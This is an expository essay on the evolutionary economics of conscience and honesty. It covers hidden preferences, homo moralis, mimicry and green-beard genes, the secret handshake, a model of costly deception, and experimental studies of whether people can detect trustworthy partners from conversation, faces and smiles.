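If preferences are completely hidden, a conscience can affect its owner's earnings only through her own actions, because other people cannot respond to it. Suppose most people act in a way that doesn't maximise their own money, given how others behave. A newcomer whose preferences lead her to a more profitable action will earn more than they do, since nobody knows she is different and so nobody adjusts to her, and her type will spread.

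A stable population must therefore play a Nash equilibrium of the game in euros, where no player could earn more by changing only her own choice. Ely and Yilankaya (2001) and Ok and Vega-Redondo (2001) established versions of this result. Ok and Vega-Redondo allowed interactions among more than two people, and Dekel and colleagues later confirmed the result for pairs.

The required recognition rate constrains what people do more than what they feel. If trustors never hand over any money, a trustee with a strong conscience earns 0, the same as a cheat, so her conscience can persist. But if even one trustor in a hundred is naive enough to trust strangers, she earns 2 from him where a cheat would earn 6, and selection starts to reduce the share of trustees with a conscience.

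Hidden dispositions can survive if people have mistaken beliefs that nothing corrects. Heller and Mohlin mention a model by Gamba (2013) in which players are right about what they see happen but may be wrong about what would follow from a move that nobody makes. For example, proposers who always offer half never learn whether responders would have taken less. A hot-tempered responder, who would reject a low offer, never receives one, so she loses no money because of her temper. This outcome is fragile, because if a few proposers tried low offers, they would discover that calculating responders accept them, and hot-tempered responders would lose money by refusing.

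Frenkel, Heller and Teper showed that several hidden biases can persist together when each roughly makes up for the errors of the others. For example, a trustor who underestimates how honest people are but enjoys trusting them may hand over his money about as often as he should.

### When like meets like

These results about hidden preferences all assume that agents meet at random, but people spend much of their time with relatives, neighbours and others who share their upbringing. In *Homo Moralis*, Alger and Weibull (2012) asked which hidden preferences survive when agents are more likely to meet their own type.

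The index of assortativity, σ, is the probability that an agent of a very rare type meets another of that type. With random meetings, σ is 0. Between full siblings, it is ½ for a rare trait that each child inherits from either parent with equal chance, because a sibling of somebody with the trait has an even chance of having it too. Learning values from the same teacher or community can also raise σ.

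Suppose everybody plays *y*, and a few newcomers play *x*. Let π(*x*, *y*) be the material payoff from playing *x* against *y*. A newcomer meets her own kind with probability σ and everybody else otherwise, so she averages

(1 − σ) π(*x*, *y*) + σ π(*x*, *x*).

Alger and Weibull imagine an agent who cares about exactly this sum. She puts some weight on her own payoff and the rest on the payoff she would get if the other player did the same as she does. They call this agent homo moralis and the second weight her degree of morality, because asking what would happen if everyone acted alike resembles Immanuel Kant's test of a moral rule. If everybody has a degree of morality equal to σ, each already chooses the action that would earn a rare newcomer the most. Any newcomer who acts differently therefore earns less, provided that only one action is best.

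When σ is 0, homo moralis cares only about her own payoff, which fits the earlier results for random meetings. As σ rises, her behaviour approaches what would be best for both. Two fruit traders with a degree of morality κ each bring 12/(3 + κ) crates. This is the familiar 4 at κ = 0 and about 3.43 at κ = ½, where each trader earns about 17.63 instead of 16.

In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 6, 4, 2 and 0, homo moralis switches from defecting to cooperating once κ exceeds ½, the same threshold that Hamilton's rule gave for relatives. With some other payoffs the change is gradual. In an example from Alger and Weibull, an exploiter gets 7, cooperators get 5, defectors get 3 and a victim gets 2. Homo moralis begins to cooperate some of the time when κ passes ¼, cooperates two times in three at ½, and always cooperates from ⅔.

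Alger and Weibull's homo moralis gains because the people she deals with tend to resemble her, and she would gain just as much if they had no idea what she was like. This explanation for kindness therefore competes with the commitment explanation. Alger and Weibull also report that homo moralis gives money away when she could keep it all, and may turn down positive offers in the ultimatum game.

An experiment by Cox (2004), which Akdeniz and Van Veelen discuss, helps distinguish the two explanations. In one version, trustees divided money that a trustor had chosen to send them. In the other, they divided the same sums, but the other player had made no choice. Trustees gave something in both versions, so some of them evidently cared about the other player regardless of what he had done, but they gave significantly more when he had trusted them. Akdeniz and Van Veelen take this as evidence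 against the idea that people simply carry over a fixed concern for others from games like the prisoner's dilemma. A disposition to repay trust fits better, since it gives trustors a reason to send money and costs the trustee nothing when nobody has trusted her.

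## What happens when the disposition can be faked

A conscience attracts partners only if other people can see signs of it, such as a blush or a hesitant voice. A mimic is an agent that shows these signs without having the disposition. In the trust game, a mimic gets the money as readily as an honest trustee does, and keeps all of it. Mimics therefore spread wherever trustors rely on the signs, until trustors lose money on average by trusting people who look honest and the signs become worthless.

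Unusual preferences are profitable only when others can see and respond to them. If a population cares about something other than money, an agent who looks like the rest but secretly cares only about money will get the same treatment at no cost. Heller and Mohlin credit this objection to the economist Larry Samuelson's *Introduction to the Evolution of Preferences* (2001), and he set it out again in *Recent Developments in Evolution and Economics* (2004).

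The objection is weaker for threats than for promises. A mimic in the trust game profits every time somebody trusts her. In the ultimatum game, a responder who merely looks stubborn does better than a truly stubborn one only when a proposer offers 1 euro, because she accepts it and the truly stubborn responder refuses. Bluffers can therefore spread unnoticed as long as nobody tests them.

Robson and Samuelson (2011), in *The Evolutionary Foundations of Preferences*, object to theories that treat tightened lips or flashing eyes as reliable clues to what a person wants. Such signals also evolved, and both animals and people mislead one another. "We cannot simply assume that mimicry is impossible," they write. They consider the approach incomplete until a single model covers how preferences, signals and reactions to signals evolve.

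In *Altruists with Green Beards: Still Kicking?* (2005), Frank allows economists to add a taste to their models only if it plausibly doesn't hamper people in competing for resources. A conscience would fail that test if people who faked one could freely exploit those who had it, so Frank needs to explain what prevents this.

### Signs that are hard to fake

Frank argues that some signs of emotion are involuntary, so a liar would find them hard to fake. Emotions affect posture, breathing, sweating, the voice and facial muscles, and few people can control all of these at once. Frank also thought that emotions such as guilt first evolved to help people resist short-term temptation. The outward signs were a by-product, which other people gradually learned to read. On his account, the signs were linked to the emotion before anyone had a reason to fake them.

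However, Frank's formal model does not show that the link between the disposition and its sign would last. Koliofotis (2021) points out in *The red-beard evolutionary explanation of human sociality* that the model contains cooperators with one kind of sign and defectors with another, but no defectors with the cooperators' sign. If such defectors are added, they drive the cooperators to extinction.

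A mimic could arise in two ways. A defector could acquire all the signs of a cooperator, which Frank thought unlikely because the machinery behind them is so complicated. Or a descendant of cooperators could keep the signs but lose the tendency to cooperate. The second way seems easier, as Heath and Rioux argued in a critique of Frank, because it only requires something to stop working.

Koliofotis replies that a single emotion causes both the sign and the behaviour. If sympathy makes a person both cooperate and look sympathetic, a mutation that removes the cooperation has to change the sympathy, and therefore the look. Biologists call such a signal an index, meaning that it is physically tied to what it indicates. This tie keeps an index honest, whereas other signals may stay honest because sending them burdens liars more or because others punish liars.

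The reply depends on whether the emotion can occur without the behaviour. Koliofotis assumes that mutations can affect cooperation only through the emotion, and argues that evolution usually modifies existing machinery, so the sign and the behaviour probably share some of it. But even a shared emotion may not guarantee cooperation. A trustee whose guilt is equivalent to losing 3 euros may blush much like one whose guilt is equivalent to losing 4, yet only the second returns the money. Selection could therefore produce near-mimics by weakening the emotion a little. Trustors would then have to judge how strong a person's guilt is, which is harder than detecting that she feels any.

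Honest people may still do worse than dishonest ones even when observers can tell them apart better than chance. In *Altruists with Green Beards* (2005), Fehr and Fischbacher report that people in a prisoner's dilemma experiment predicted one another's choices better than chance, but selfish players earned more than those who cooperated conditionally. They concluded that evolution would favour the selfish players. Frank disputed their interpretation.

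### Green beards

Biologists have a similar puzzle about genes. W. D. Hamilton imagined a gene that gives its carriers a visible label and makes them recognise and help others with the same label. Richard Dawkins named the idea after his example of a label, a green beard. Such a gene could spread even among strangers, because its carriers would be helping copies of it. But a mutant with the beard that helps nobody, called a falsebeard, would receive help without giving any. *Green beards in the light of indirect genetic effects* explains that theorists therefore expected green beards to be rare, since one gene, or several very close together, would have to produce both the label and the help.

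Biologists have nevertheless found several candidates, and have made mimics of some in the laboratory. The slime mould *Dictyostelium discoideum* lives as single cells until food runs out. The cells then gather into a structure in which about 80% become spores and 20% die to form a stalk that helps the spores disperse. In *The greenbeard gene tgrB1 regulates altruism and cheating in Dictyostelium discoideum* (2024), Katoh-Kurasawa, Lehmann and Shaulsky studied two neighbouring genes, one for a signal on the cell's surface and one for the receptor that detects it. They deleted the receptor gene but left the signal intact.

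These mutants mostly avoided the stalk when mixed half and half with normal cells. They produced 1.4 million spores, compared with fewer than 200,000 when they developed alone. The normal cells became 24% less efficient at making spores. The mutants could exploit only cells with a matching signal, so the signal gave them access to the help.

But the mutants did not take over when mixed with especially altruistic cells, whose receptors were permanently switched on. The mutants made 1.4 million spores and the altruistic cells made 3.1 million. The receptor is also needed for normal development, so a cell that loses it cheats well but makes spores badly. A person without a conscience could be at a similar disadvantage if the emotions behind conscience also serve other purposes.

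In fission yeast, the help and the label are nearly the same thing. Wu and Han (2026), in *A gradient green-beard gene in fission yeast*, studied a gene for a sticky surface protein that makes cells clump in acid, where clumping protects them. Making the protein slows growth when conditions are good. Cells without the gene are cheats, because when the two types grow together in acid, they reduce the number of cells that make the protein.

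These cheats have trouble getting into the clumps because they lack the protein. After 36 hours in an evenly mixed culture, cells that made the protein made up more than 80% of the cells in the clumps and less than 20% of those floating free. Cheats that started at about 1% of the population stayed at that level in normal conditions and became rarer in acid. In a test with a strain that switches the gene on in response to acid, the separation was less complete and many cheats ended up inside the clumps.

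These results support part of Frank's answer, since a sign can be hard to fake when the body part that produces it also performs the function it signals. Stickiness is such a sign. Blushing does not itself make a person return money, so its reliability as a sign depends on its link with guilt.

### The secret handshake

A signal can also start cooperation where there was none. In his 1990 paper on the secret handshake, Arthur Robson showed how a few newcomers could do this in a population stuck in a bad outcome, such as a population of defectors in the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 6, 4, 2 and 0.

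1. A few newcomers appear who use a signal nobody else uses, which is the handshake. They cooperate with anyone who returns it and defect against everyone else.
2. Against the old defectors, the newcomers earn 2, as everyone does. Against one another they earn 4. If they make up a share *s* of the population, they average 2 + 2*s*, which is always more than the defectors' 2, so they spread until everybody gives the handshake and cooperates.
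3. A mimic then appears who gives the handshake and defects. It earns 6 from each cooperator, who would earn 4 in its place, and 2 from another mimic, where a cooperator would earn 0. Mimics are always 2 ahead, so they spread until everyone gives the handshake and defects.
4. The population is back to earning 2 each, and the handshake no longer means anything. If some other signal is still unused, a new group can start again with that.

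The mimic in step 3 succeeds because defecting against a cooperator yields 6, while cooperators get 4 from each other. If defecting yielded only 3, the mimic would do worse than the cooperators, and the handshake would bring lasting cooperation. So the handshake moves a population permanently to the best outcome only if no single member could gain by departing from it. Otherwise, cooperation lasts until someone learns to fake the signal.

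The first two steps can also fail, because there may be no unused signal left, or the existing population may react to an unfamiliar signal in a way that leaves the newcomers worse off. Samuelson cited Robson's argument as his reason for thinking that "all bets are off" once signals can evolve.

### A price on deception

Heller and Mohlin took a first step towards the kind of model that Robson and Samuelson had asked for, by letting the ability to deceive evolve together with preferences. Each agent's type consists of a utility function, which ranks every combination of actions in the game, and a cognitive level, which is a whole number starting at 1. Level 1 carries no penalty, and the penalty rises with each level, without limit.

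This cost reduces an agent's material payoff. It could represent the energy a larger brain uses, or the skills someone fails to learn because she was practising deception.

Agents from a large population meet at random. If their levels differ, the agent with the higher level deceives the other with some probability. A successful deceiver knows her victim's exact preferences and can make him believe anything about what she will do. He then chooses the action he prefers given that belief. She can therefore get a conditional cooperator to cooperate by persuading him that she will too, but she can't get cooperation from an agent who prefers to defect whatever his partner does.

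Agents of the same level never deceive each other. When there is no deception, each agent sees the other's preferences, and the two play a Nash equilibrium of the game defined by those preferences. Selection still acts on material payoffs, minus a deduction for each type's level.

A population is stable in this model if its existing types earn at least as much as any small group of newcomers after they enter. This must hold in every equilibrium the two groups might reach while the existing types keep treating one another as before.

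Heller and Mohlin's first theorem is that, in a stable population, agents with the highest level must play efficiently when they meet others of their own type, reaching the largest possible total payoff. When they deceive a lower-level agent, they must earn as much as the deception allows. No lower-level agent can earn more than the efficient payoff against them.

The proof of the first part uses the secret handshake. If the highest type played inefficiently with its own kind, newcomers of the same level could copy its behaviour towards everyone else and play efficiently among themselves. They would earn as much from the others and more from one another, so they would spread. Mimics cannot pass as newcomers, because agents of the same level always see one another's preferences. The theorem therefore holds even if a slightly higher level barely reduces an agent's payoff and lets it deceive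 lower agents every time.

The second theorem extends this to everybody if the game meets two conditions. The game must be what Heller and Mohlin call generic, with no coincidental ties between payoffs, and its highest total payoff must come from both players choosing the same action. All agents in a stable population then take that action in every match. The prisoner's dilemma meets both conditions, since two cooperators get 8 between them, more than any other pair. Cooperation is therefore the only outcome that could be stable.

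The proof first shows that every type must play efficiently with its own kind. It then rules out mixtures of types that cooperate only with their own kind. Suppose two such types each earn 4 with their own kind and 2 with the other. In equal numbers, both average 3. If one of them rises to 51% of the population by chance, it averages 3.02 while the other averages 2.98, so it keeps growing and the mixture does not last.

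A stable population of cooperators contains no deceivers. Everyone earns the same from the game, so anyone who had spent resources to reach a higher level would be worse off than the rest. Everyone must therefore be at level 1.

### Testing whether cooperation is stable

The theorems describe what a stable population would look like, but they don't establish that one exists. To show that one does, Heller and Mohlin add the condition that the game has a punishment action, which keeps the other player below the efficient payoff whatever he does. Defecting is such an action here, since it leaves the other player with at most 2.

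The cooperators also have to be strict about whom they cooperate with. The player in the earlier example, who would feel guilt equivalent to losing 3 if she defected against a cooperator, is too lenient. Suppose a newcomer openly defects one time in four. She still cooperates with him, because cooperating is worth 4 × ¾ = 3 to her and defecting is worth 3 × ¾ + 2 × ¼ = 2.75. Without deceiving her, he averages 4.50, more than the 4 that players like her each earn with one another.

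Heller and Mohlin's cooperators are indifferent between cooperating and defecting with a partner who is certain to cooperate, and by convention they cooperate. If there is any chance that the partner will defect, they prefer to defect. Someone who cheats openly therefore earns a payoff of at most 2 from them, and a newcomer can do better than they do only by deceiving them.

Let *k* be the cost of a higher level and *q* the probability that an agent of that level deceives an agent of level 1. A deceiver gets 6 when she succeeds and at most 4 when she fails, so she averages at most

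6*q* + 4(1 − *q*) − *k* = 4 + 2*q* − *k*.

The cooperators get 4. They do at least as well as she does when 2*q* ≤ *k*, which means

*k*/*q* ≥ 2.

The 2 on the right is what a defector gains by cheating a cooperator, 6 − 4. The ratio on the left is the cost of deception per successful attempt. Cooperation is stable only if that cost is at least as large as the gain.

| Cost of the higher level | Chance of deceiving | Cost divided by chance | Deceiver's average | Is cooperation stable? |
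|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20% | 2.5 | 3.90 | yes |
| 0.5 | 25% | 2 | 4.00 | yes, just |
| 0.5 | 50% | 1 | 4.50 | no |
| 0.2 | 10% | 2 | 4.00 | yes, just |

Every available level has to pass this test. If level 2 means giving up 0.5 in payoff and deceives 20% of the time, its ratio of payoff lost to deception rate is 2.5. If level 3 means giving up 0.9 but deceives 60% of the time, its ratio is only 1.5, and newcomers at level 3 can invade.

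Frank's claim about involuntary signs is, in effect, that this ratio is high. If a blush gives liars away nine times in ten, a cost of just 0.2 protects cooperators. But the test becomes harder to pass as the stakes rise. If payoffs were ten times larger, cheating would gain 20, and the deceiver in the first row of the table would do very well unless the cost of her skill rose too.

If cooperation fails the test, nothing else is stable either. Newcomers who recognise one another and cooperate can invade a population of defectors. Heller and Mohlin conjecture that the population would cycle endlessly between periods when nearly everybody is naive and cooperative and periods when agents of different levels coexist and do worse. Frank's model, by contrast, settles at a fixed mixture of cooperators and defectors.

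Agents with different levels of cleverness can coexist stably in some games with tied payoffs. In rock-paper-scissors, for instance, cleverer agents can win just enough more often to make up for the extra effort their cleverness takes. Everyone's effort then produces nothing overall, since whatever one player wins the other loses.

### What the model leaves out

Some of the model's simplifications favour deceivers. A deceiver always knows whether her deception has worked, and her victims don't become more suspicious as lies become common. Heller and Mohlin defend the second assumption by arguing that every liar tells a different story, so nobody hears the same one often enough to learn from it. They expect cooperative populations would remain stable if deception were weaker.

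Other simplifications favour cooperators. The model covers a single game, but a talent for deception is useful in many. If an agent gave up 0.5 to acquire it and could use it in four games like this one, with a 20% chance of success in each, she would gain 1.60 in all, and cooperation would no longer be safe. The model also uses a single number for both the ability to deceive and the ability to detect deception, so nobody can be good at lying but bad at spotting lies. But agents can't choose their partners, so the model misses the advantage that honest people gain by seeking one another out.

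The model also has no signs such as blushes or handshakes, because agents who aren't deceived see one another's preferences directly. It therefore doesn't explain how a sign becomes reliable or how people learn to trust it, which was part of what Robson and Samuelson wanted explained.

The most important assumption is that two agents of the same level always see what the other cares about. Heller and Mohlin find that if the probability of this is anything below 1, cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma is not stable, however large the penalty for deception. Because no other outcome can be stable either, no population is stable.

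The strict and soft cooperators described above suggest why. If agents fail to read a partner 1% of the time and there are a few defectors, a strict cooperator who can't read her partner faces a small chance of defection, so she defects against every partner she can't read. A soft cooperator would overlook this risk, but newcomers could then occasionally cheat her openly.

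## Whether people can tell who is trustworthy

Honest trustees replace cheats in the trust game only if trustors recognise them more than two thirds of the time. Researchers have tested this ability by asking people to predict what strangers will do in games played for money. The share of correct predictions can mislead because it depends on how common cooperation is. If 90% of players cooperate, someone who always predicts cooperation is right 90% of the time without knowing anything about the individual players. A fair test compares people's accuracy with that of random guesses that predict cooperation equally often.

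### Talking to a stranger

Robert Frank tested his theory with Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan in *The Evolution of One-Shot Cooperation* (1993). They put 99 students into groups of three strangers and let each group talk for half an hour. The students knew that each would then play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma with each of the other two, so anyone planning to defect had a reason to seem friendly. They could make promises, but nothing enforced those promises. If one player defected and the other cooperated, the defector earned $3 and the cooperator nothing. Two cooperators earned $2 each, and two defectors earned $1 each.

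The students made 198 predictions. They predicted cooperation 161 times and were right 130 times. They predicted defection 37 times and were right 21 times. Overall, 76% of their predictions were correct, compared with the 65% expected from random guesses in the same proportions. Players who were predicted to defect did so 57% of the time, more than twice the overall rate of 26%.

Jeannette Brosig repeated the test in Germany in *Identifying Cooperative Behavior* (2002). Her 143 participants had ten-minute conversations with several partners, one at a time. Reed, Zeglen and Schmidt (2012) ran another version with 158 people, using the payoffs from the prisoner's dilemma above (6, 4, 2 and 0) in dollars. Accuracy was above chance in both studies.

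Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay (2016), in *We can see inside*, added three experiments and reanalysed Brosig's data, allowing for the fact that several predictions by one person are not independent. They measured accuracy by an odds ratio, which is the odds that a judge predicts cooperation when the partner is a cooperator, divided by the odds when the partner is a defector. A ratio of 1 means no skill. The table's figure for Frank's study comes from the raw counts above and does not allow for repeated predictions by the same person.

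| Experiment | Participants | Predictions | Conversation | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank and colleagues | 99 | 198 | 30 minutes, groups of 3 | 5.5 |
| Brosig | 143 | 394 | 10 minutes, pairs | 2.6 (1.7 to 4.0) |
| Sparks and colleagues, study 1 | 60 | 168 | 25 minutes, groups of 3 or 4 | 0.9 (0.5 to 1.7) |
| Study 2 | 84 | 167 | 30 minutes, groups of 3 | 2.2 (1.03 to 4.6) |
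| Study 3 | 158 | 283 | 10 to 20 minutes, groups of 2 or 3 | 4.0 (1.7 to 9.5) |

Across all six experiments, including the one by Reed, Zeglen and Schmidt, the combined ratio was 2.2, with an interval from 1.3 to 3.6. A judge equally good at spotting cooperators and defectors would reach 2.2 by being right about 60% of the time. The results differ between experiments by more than chance would explain. The experiment that failed had the largest groups, which may have given people less time to judge each other. In the most successful of the three new experiments, players knew that their partners would learn what they had done. This gave them a reason other than conscience to behave well, though it is not obvious why it would make their behavior easier to predict.

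Sparks and colleagues left out players who openly said they would defect, because everybody believed them. So the accuracy doesn't come from such announcements.

When people don't know that a game is coming, they seem to lose the ability to tell who will cooperate. Manson, Gervais and Kline (2013), in *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during “Small Talk” with Strangers*, recruited 105 students for what they described as a study of small talk. Groups of three strangers of the same sex chatted for ten minutes and only then learned that they would play a prisoner's dilemma with each other. About two thirds of their choices were cooperative. The players guessed how each partner had treated them and were right 109 times out of 206, against 108 expected by chance. They did no better at guessing how the other two had treated each other.

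Manson and colleagues also showed films of the conversations to outsiders. Viewers who knew about the game beforehand did no better than chance. The 70 viewers who didn't know were right 228 times out of 409, against 210 expected by chance, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Nearly all of their success came when they judged somebody of the opposite sex. Manson and colleagues had not predicted this pattern, so it needs a new test before anybody relies on it.

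In 87% of cases, players expected the other person to make the same choice they had made towards that person. This habit might also explain part of the success in the earlier experiments. If discussing the game led some groups to cooperate and others not to, members of a group would tend to behave alike, and a player who expected others to do as she did would beat chance without reading anyone's character. It would help to know whether players in those experiments made their predictions before or after choosing, but only Reed, Zeglen and Schmidt clearly asked for predictions first.

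Some players may also have misread the signs. After controlling for each player's own choice, Manson and colleagues found that players expected more cooperation from partners who scored higher on a questionnaire measuring callousness and manipulativeness. Charm helps untrustworthy people pass as trustworthy, and a ten-minute chat gives them plenty of time to use it.

### Promises and lies

Contestants on television play for far more than the dollar or two a student gains by defecting in an experiment. In *Can Observers Predict Trustworthiness?* (2012), Michèle Belot, V. Bhaskar and Jeroen van de Ven showed laboratory subjects a game show whose last round was a prisoner's dilemma. The subjects estimated how likely each contestant was to cooperate, once before the contestants talked to each other and once afterwards. Their estimates averaged 7 percentage points higher for contestants who went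 on to cooperate than for those who defected.

The subjects correctly expected women, and contestants who had volunteered a promise, to cooperate more often. When the host asked a contestant directly what she intended to do, the subjects could to some extent tell a true answer from a lie. A volunteered promise is therefore some evidence that a contestant will cooperate, even with large sums at stake. But the 7-point gap is small, and an observer who thinks a typical cooperator will share with 57% probability and a typical defector with 50% will treat them almost identically.

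Lie detection is the closest skill to judging trustworthiness that psychologists have studied on a large scale. In *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (2006), Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo pooled 206 papers covering 24,483 judges. When half the statements were true, judges with no special aids classified 54% correctly, compared with 50% expected by chance. They correctly classified 61% of truths but only 47% of lies, because people tend to believe what they hear. Most of these liars had little to lose, however, and people who fear exposure may be easier to detect.

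### Faces

In *You can judge a book by its cover*, Yamagishi, Tanida and colleagues found that people who saw only photographs remembered the faces of cheats better than those of cooperators, even without knowing which were which. But in the last experiment, people also thought they recognised cheats they had never seen. Cheats' faces may therefore be distinctive or familiar in some way, but finding a face distinctive or familiar is not the same as knowing that the person is a cheat.

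In a sequel published under the same title, Verplaetse, Vanneste and Braeckman (2007) photographed players at different moments of a one-shot prisoner's dilemma and asked judges who didn't know the players' choices to sort the faces into cooperators and defectors. The judges did better than chance only with photographs taken while a player was making the decision that counted, not with portraits taken beforehand. This suggests that a face can reveal a decision but not necessarily a disposition. That is a difficulty for the commitment theory, because a trustor has to decide whether to hand over his money before the trustee faces any temptation, and so before there is a decision for the trustee's face to reveal.

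In *Accuracy in discrimination of self-reported cooperators using static facial information*, Little, Jones, DeBruine and colleagues (2013) asked 193 people how they would behave in a prisoner's dilemma. They found that strangers who saw only neutral portraits could pick out those who said they would cooperate at rates above chance. This is weak evidence about conduct, because people can say they would cooperate without giving anything up.

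*The Modular Nature of Trustworthiness Detection* (2013), by Jean-François Bonnefon, Astrid Hopfensitz and Wim De Neys, reports five trust-game studies that used real choices. Subjects had some ability to tell good trustees from bad ones by their faces, and neither intelligence nor a distracting task affected it. The ability became weaker when the photographs also showed hair and clothing, because people then relied on conscious reasoning about what they saw. Most people still preferred the fuller photographs. In a later review, the three researchers described accuracy from still pictures as slight and doubted that it would be much use in everyday life.

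Bastian Jaeger and colleagues again tested whether people can judge trustworthiness from faces in *Can People Detect the Trustworthiness of Strangers Based on Their Facial Appearance?* (2022). In one study 131 students decided which people in photographs to trust, and in another 266 students predicted which had been trustworthy. Both groups earned more by being right. Their decisions and predictions were unrelated to how trustworthy the people had been. Cropping out the hair and clothing didn't make them more accurate.

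The failure could be due to chance, since a weak ability would show up in some experiments and not in others. In *Accuracy in Facial Trustworthiness Impressions* (2022), Yong Zhi Foo and colleagues combined the published results and found a correlation of 0.14 across faces between how trustworthy people looked and how trustworthy they were. Looks therefore accounted for about 2% of the variance in conduct (0.14 squared), which the researchers considered too little to be of practical use.

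### Smiles and gestures

Moving faces and bodies should carry more information than photographs, and Frank's theory relies on them. To find the cues people use to judge trustworthiness, DeSteno, Breazeal, Frank and colleagues (2012), in *Detecting the Trustworthiness of Novel Partners in Economic Exchange*, had pairs of strangers talk either face to face or through an online chat. Each person then received tokens worth twice as much to the partner as to the holder, and chose how many to give away. People who had met in person predicted their partner's gift more accurately than those who had chatted online.

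DeSteno and his co-authors then looked for gestures that went with stinginess. No single gesture predicted it, but people who often leaned back, crossed their arms, touched their hands and touched their faces gave away fewer tokens. To check that partners were reacting to these gestures and not to something else that accompanied them, they had a humanoid robot perform the four gestures while it talked with people. People expected fewer tokens from the robot when it made these gestures than when it made others.

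The robot has no conscience and no wish to cheat, so the experiment also shows how easily someone can produce such cues without having the trait. A cheat has to keep his hands still, which may be harder. But the cues may not be reliable. Manson and colleagues had two assistants independently code the gestures using DeSteno's instructions, and the two agreed almost perfectly. Players who made the four gestures more often were no more likely to defect, and observers didn't expect them to be.

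Smiles are a somewhat better guide to who will cooperate. Reed, Zeglen and Schmidt filmed players talking and coded their facial movements. Players who smiled more were more likely to cooperate, while those who showed contempt were more likely to defect. Psychologists often distinguish a felt smile, which also tightens the muscle around the eyes, from a polite one that moves only the mouth. Reed and DeScioli report that both kinds predicted cooperation, although the felt smile should have predicted it much better if cheats could not fake it. Partners who saw these smiles were not reliably more likely to cooperate in return. They may have distrusted the smiles, or believed them and seen a chance to take advantage.

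People can control the muscle around the eyes. In *Can Duchenne Smiles Be Feigned?* (2009), Eva Krumhuber and Antony Manstead compared people who smiled at something funny with people who smiled on request, and the eye muscle tightened about as often in both groups. Viewers could still tell many of the posed smiles from the spontaneous ones, particularly in moving images. Timing and symmetry were better clues than the eyes.

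Posing a convincing smile may therefore take effort or talent, even if almost anyone can move the right muscles. Samuele Centorrino and colleagues tested this in *Honest Signaling in Trust Interactions* (2015). Trustees recorded short video clips, which trustors watched before deciding whether to send them money. Trustors sent more to people whose smiles other viewers had rated as genuine, and those people returned more on average. The smiles were also more convincing when trustees had more money at stake. Sparks and colleagues would call this an incentive to deceive, since a cheat gains most from a good smile when the sums are large. Centorrino and colleagues instead take it as evidence that smiling convincingly takes effort and that people with more to share try harder.

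This result is the most favourable to Frank, because the smiles came from people with a reason to fake them. Cheats could still pass as trustworthy, because if a trustee can improve her smile by trying harder, a sufficiently motivated cheat can too.

### Judging people by their moral opinions

People also judge character from what somebody says is right and wrong. Jim Everett, David Pizarro and Molly Crockett studied this in *Inference of Trustworthiness From Intuitive Moral Judgments* (2016) using sacrificial dilemmas, in which a person can save several lives by killing one, for example by pushing a man off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley. Some people refuse because they think killing is wrong whatever the result, while others accept because more people survive.

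Across five studies, people preferred partners who refused to kill one person to save several. They rated these partners as more moral and trustworthy, and gave them more money in the trust game. The preference makes sense if trustors worry that someone who will kill to save more lives might also keep their money when that pays better, whereas someone who treats a rule as binding may treat a promise the same way. Everett, Pizarro and Crockett proposed that such moral intuitions spread because they made people attractive partners.

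The preference also holds outside the laboratory. In *Moral Dilemmas and Trust in Leaders During a Global Health Crisis* (2021), Everett and colleagues asked nearly 24,000 people in 22 countries about leaders who took positions on dilemmas from the COVID-19 pandemic. People had less trust in leaders who endorsed harming some people to help a larger number, but more trust in leaders who endorsed helping everyone impartially, at home or abroad. Both positions are based on consequences, so people seem to distrust the willingness to use others rather than reasoning about consequences in general.

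In *People Making Deontological Judgments in the Trapdoor Dilemma Are Perceived to Be More Prosocial in Economic Games Than They Actually Are* (2018), Valerio Capraro and colleagues tested whether the people who refuse deserve the extra trust. In the trapdoor dilemma, a switch, rather than a push, drops the man onto the track. Other people expected refusers to be more generous to strangers and to return more money in a trust game, but refusers were no more generous and returned no more money.

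People can express an opinion about a trolley dilemma without giving anything up, so a cheat who knows what trustors like to hear can offer the right one. The people who helped without checking the price did prove more trustworthy, and they had given up money and the chance to decline an expensive favour. That difference may explain why helping without checking was a sign of trustworthiness and opinions about the dilemma were not, although Capraro's subjects had no particular reason to lie about the dilemma. Their opinions about killing may have had little to do with how they treat other people's money.

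### How far people are from two thirds

Frank's students were right 76% of the time, but predicting that every player would cooperate would have been right 74% of the time. The 76% can't be compared directly with the two thirds required for honesty in the trust game, because the two thirds refers to the probability *p* that a trustor knows for certain what kind of trustee he faces. If the students had known the truth in a proportion *p* of cases and guessed cooperation or defection in the rest, in the same proportions as before, they would have been right in *p* + (1 − *p*) × 65% of cases. This comes to 76% when *p* is about one third, which is about half the required level.

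Real judges don't sort partners into known and unknown types, and they sometimes mistake an honest person for a cheat. Comparing what trustees earn is more direct. A cheat earns three times as much per act of trust as an honest trustee, so honest trustees earn more overall only if they are trusted more than three times as often. The table compares this threshold with the laboratory results, counting a prediction of cooperation, or a belief that a statement is true, as a decision to trust.

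| | Honest people who pass as honest | Cheats who pass as honest | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needed for honesty to pay | 100% | 33% | 3 |
| Frank and colleagues, half an hour of talk | 89% | 60% | 1.5 |
| Sparks and colleagues, six experiments, if judges are equally good with both types | 60% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Bond and DePaulo, truths and lies | 61% | 53% | 1.2 |
| Manson and colleagues, small talk | no detectable difference | | about 1 |

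Each of these is well below 3. The comparison is rough, because a player's choice in a prisoner's dilemma depends partly on what she expects from her partner, while a trustee already has the money when she chooses. Even for a trustee who returned only 3.50, the required ratio would be 2.4.

A trustor can gain from judging who is trustworthy even when this fails to protect honest trustees. If trustees were like Frank's students, a trustor who trusted everybody would get back an average of 2.95 euros for his 3. If he trusted only those who seemed likely to cooperate, 81% of them would repay him and he would get 3.23. Even then, cheats would average 3.58 euros and honest trustees 1.78, so selection would favour the cheats.

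Several people's judgments could together identify honest trustees better than one person's. If three people each judged a trustee as accurately as Frank's students did, and independently of one another, 71% of honest trustees would pass all three judgments and only 21% of cheats would, making honest trustees 3.3 times as likely to pass. But Manson and colleagues found that different observers of the same person agreed no more often than chance, which suggests that the observers had little information to combine. The judgments would also not be independent if the same charming smile swayed all three people.

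Knowing someone longer should also help, but the evidence is limited. In Brosig's experiment, the few people who already knew each other predicted each other's choices perfectly. In the first study by Sparks and colleagues, acquaintances were right 70% of the time, below the 74.5% expected by chance.

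## What changes when agents can read each other's code

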